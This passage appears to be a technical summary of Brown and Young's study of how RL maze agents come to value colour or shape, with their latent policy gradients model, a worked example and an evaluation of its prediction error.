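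The colour of the floor may matter more. On a black floor, a red line shows up only in the red channel and a blue line only in the blue channel. On a white floor, which is bright in every channel, a red cross appears as a dark cross in the green and blue channels, and a blue cross appears as a dark cross in the red and green channels. A network that detects a dark cross in the green channel would therefore detect red, blue and black crosses, so it would seem to follow shape. The floor in Brown and Young's mazes must have been lighter than black, since black objects and walls had to be visible against it.

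This explanation is an inference, but one result is evidence that the floor matters. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a grey background, which made lines of every colour visible in all three channels, the difference between red and green lines disappeared. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same coloured shapes with black floors and with white ones.

### How an earlier goal affects a later one

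The experiments with two goals in sequence show that an agent's preference between colour and shape also depends on what it learned before. Brown and Young found three effects:

- **Old preferences persist.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, in addition to crosses.
- **A repeated feature grows stronger.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than an agent trained only on the red cross did.
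- **A repeated feature inhibits a new one.** The same agent valued crosses much less than the agent trained only on the red cross.

The last effect resembles blocking in animals, and the learning curves fit this explanation. When the goal changed, reward usually fell and then recovered. In some sequences it didn't fall, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

The order of the goals matters when they share a feature. Agents valued crosses much more if the cross was part of the first goal rather than the second. When the goals shared no feature, reversing their order made little difference.

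### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

**The value of an object.** A list $\phi$ describes each object, with an entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The ten numbers that change in training are the latent variables $w$. The object's value is

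$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is the saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries control how quickly the simulated agent comes to value each feature. Its other entries let training on one feature change the value of another.

The probability that the agent reaches the goal, rather than nothing, is

$$p = \frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

With two objects, the probability of reaching the first is $e^{v_1}/(1+e^{v_1}+e^{v_2})$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

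**The update.** Training raises the probability of reaching the goal, with a bonus for remaining uncertain:

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the simulated agent further from certain success. The gradient is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = 1 + \tau \log\frac{1-p}{p} = 1 - \tau v, \qquad \frac{dp}{dv} = p(1-p), \qquad \nabla_w v = S^\top \phi$$

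The first simplifies because $(1-p)/p = e^{-v}$. Multiplying them gives

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\; p(1-p)\; S^\top \phi$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same as in an ordinary policy gradient. The factor $1-\tau v$ stops learning when the goal's value $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. It acts like the shared error term in the Rescorla–Wagner model, because the goal's features contribute to one total and stop changing together.

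**Training as projection.** The goal's value equals $1/\tau$ for many different settings of $w$. With two latent variables these settings form a line, with three a plane, and with ten a hyperplane. The direction $S^\top\phi$ is at right angles to it, and every update moves $w$ in that direction. Training to convergence therefore takes $w$ from its starting point $w_0$ straight to the nearest point on the hyperplane:

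$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi\rVert^2}\; S^\top \phi$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of its target. Training on a later goal moves $w$ from where the earlier goal left it to the nearest point on a different hyperplane, so the result can depend on the order of the goals.

**A red cross.** Suppose red has a saliency of 1, cross has a saliency of 2, and there are no effects between features. Let $\tau = 0.5$, so the target value is 2, and start from zero. For a red cross, $S^\top\phi = (1, 2)$ and its squared length is 5, so

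$$w = \tfrac{2}{5}\,(1, 2) = (0.4,\ 0.8)$$

Multiplying by the saliencies again gives red a value of 0.4 and cross a value of 1.6. Doubling the saliency quadruples the value, because saliency affects both how fast the latent variable grows and how much that variable contributes to the value. This agent would reach the cross 67% of the time, the ring 20% and neither 13% if offered a blue cross and a red ring.

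Suppose the agent trains on a red diamond before the goal changes to a red cross, and diamond and blue each have a saliency of 1. Red and diamond each get a value of 1 in the first stage. The red cross then starts with a value of 1 from red, so the shortfall is 1 instead of 2. Training on the cross adds 0.2 to the value of red and 0.8 to the value of cross. The table compares this with other sequences.

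| Training goals | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The example reproduces the three effects. The value of diamond persists after training on a blue diamond, red grows stronger when it is repeated, and cross gets only half its usual value if the agent trained on red first. The order of the goals can also reverse the preference between colour and shape. After a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent prefers a red ring (1.2) to a blue cross (0.8), but it prefers the blue cross (1.6) if the goals come in the opposite order.

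**Adding a distractor.** A distractor can weaken old values, because the update also lowers the values of the distractor's features in proportion to the probability $p_d$ that the agent goes for it. The direction of the update becomes

$$(1-p)\, S^\top\phi_{\text{goal}} - p_d\, S^\top\phi_{\text{distractor}}$$

Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond, and the agent reaches the goal 50% of the time, the distractor 30% and neither 20%. Before multiplying by the saliencies, cross gains 0.5, diamond loses 0.3 and red gains $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. If the agent always reached one of the two, red would gain nothing. A distractor with the goal's colour thus acts like a distinguishing level, because colour no longer identifies the rewarded object.

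### How well the method predicts

Brown and Young adjusted the saliency matrix until the simulated preferences matched those of real agents. Including $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$, the model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents.

The fitted numbers match the individual cases. Starting from zero, they imply that an agent trained on a red cross gets 67% of the goal's value from the shape and 33% from the colour. For a red diamond, the split is 44% shape and 56% colour. The fit also includes effects between features. For example, training on a cross makes rings less attractive.

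Brown and Young measured the errors with the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared the full model with simpler versions in two tests. In the first, they fitted and tested each version on all the agents. In the second, which was harder, they fitted each version to agents with one training goal and predicted the choices of agents with two.

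| Version of the model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error when fitted to one goal and tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model transferred well from one goal to two, with about half the error of uniform guessing. When fitted to agents trained without distractors, it also predicted the behaviour of agents trained with them. When fitted to all agents, its error was not far above 0.125, the lowest possible for any model that adds up separate values for an object's features.

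Training history clearly matters, because the version that uses only the last goal does much worse. The evidence that order matters is weaker. Ignoring order raised the error by 0.017 in the harder test, but by only 0.002 in the fit to all agents, which is less than the standard error in cross-validation. The evidence may be weak because few sequences can show an effect of order. Of the 96 agents trained on two goals without distractors, 48 had goals with no common feature and 8 had the same goal twice, so order should matter much for only the remaining 40.

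A more basic limitation is that the saliency matrix comes from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The model can predict the outcome of a new sequence of familiar features, but it can't predict how strongly agents will respond to a new shape until someone has observed them responding to it. Measuring availability in the network before training might provide the saliency values independently, but Brown and Young did not try this.

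They also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated runs, which is reasonable for averages such as the strength of crosses. But the model predicts the same preferences for every agent with the same training goals, even though the 100 agents trained on a yellow line differed widely. Some of the model's remaining error may therefore be variation between seeds that no description of the training goals could predict.

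All the agents used the same algorithm and architecture in one kind of maze. The saliencies would probably change with the network, object size or floor colour, so a matrix fitted to these mazes can't be used to estimate the saliencies of a coin and a wall.
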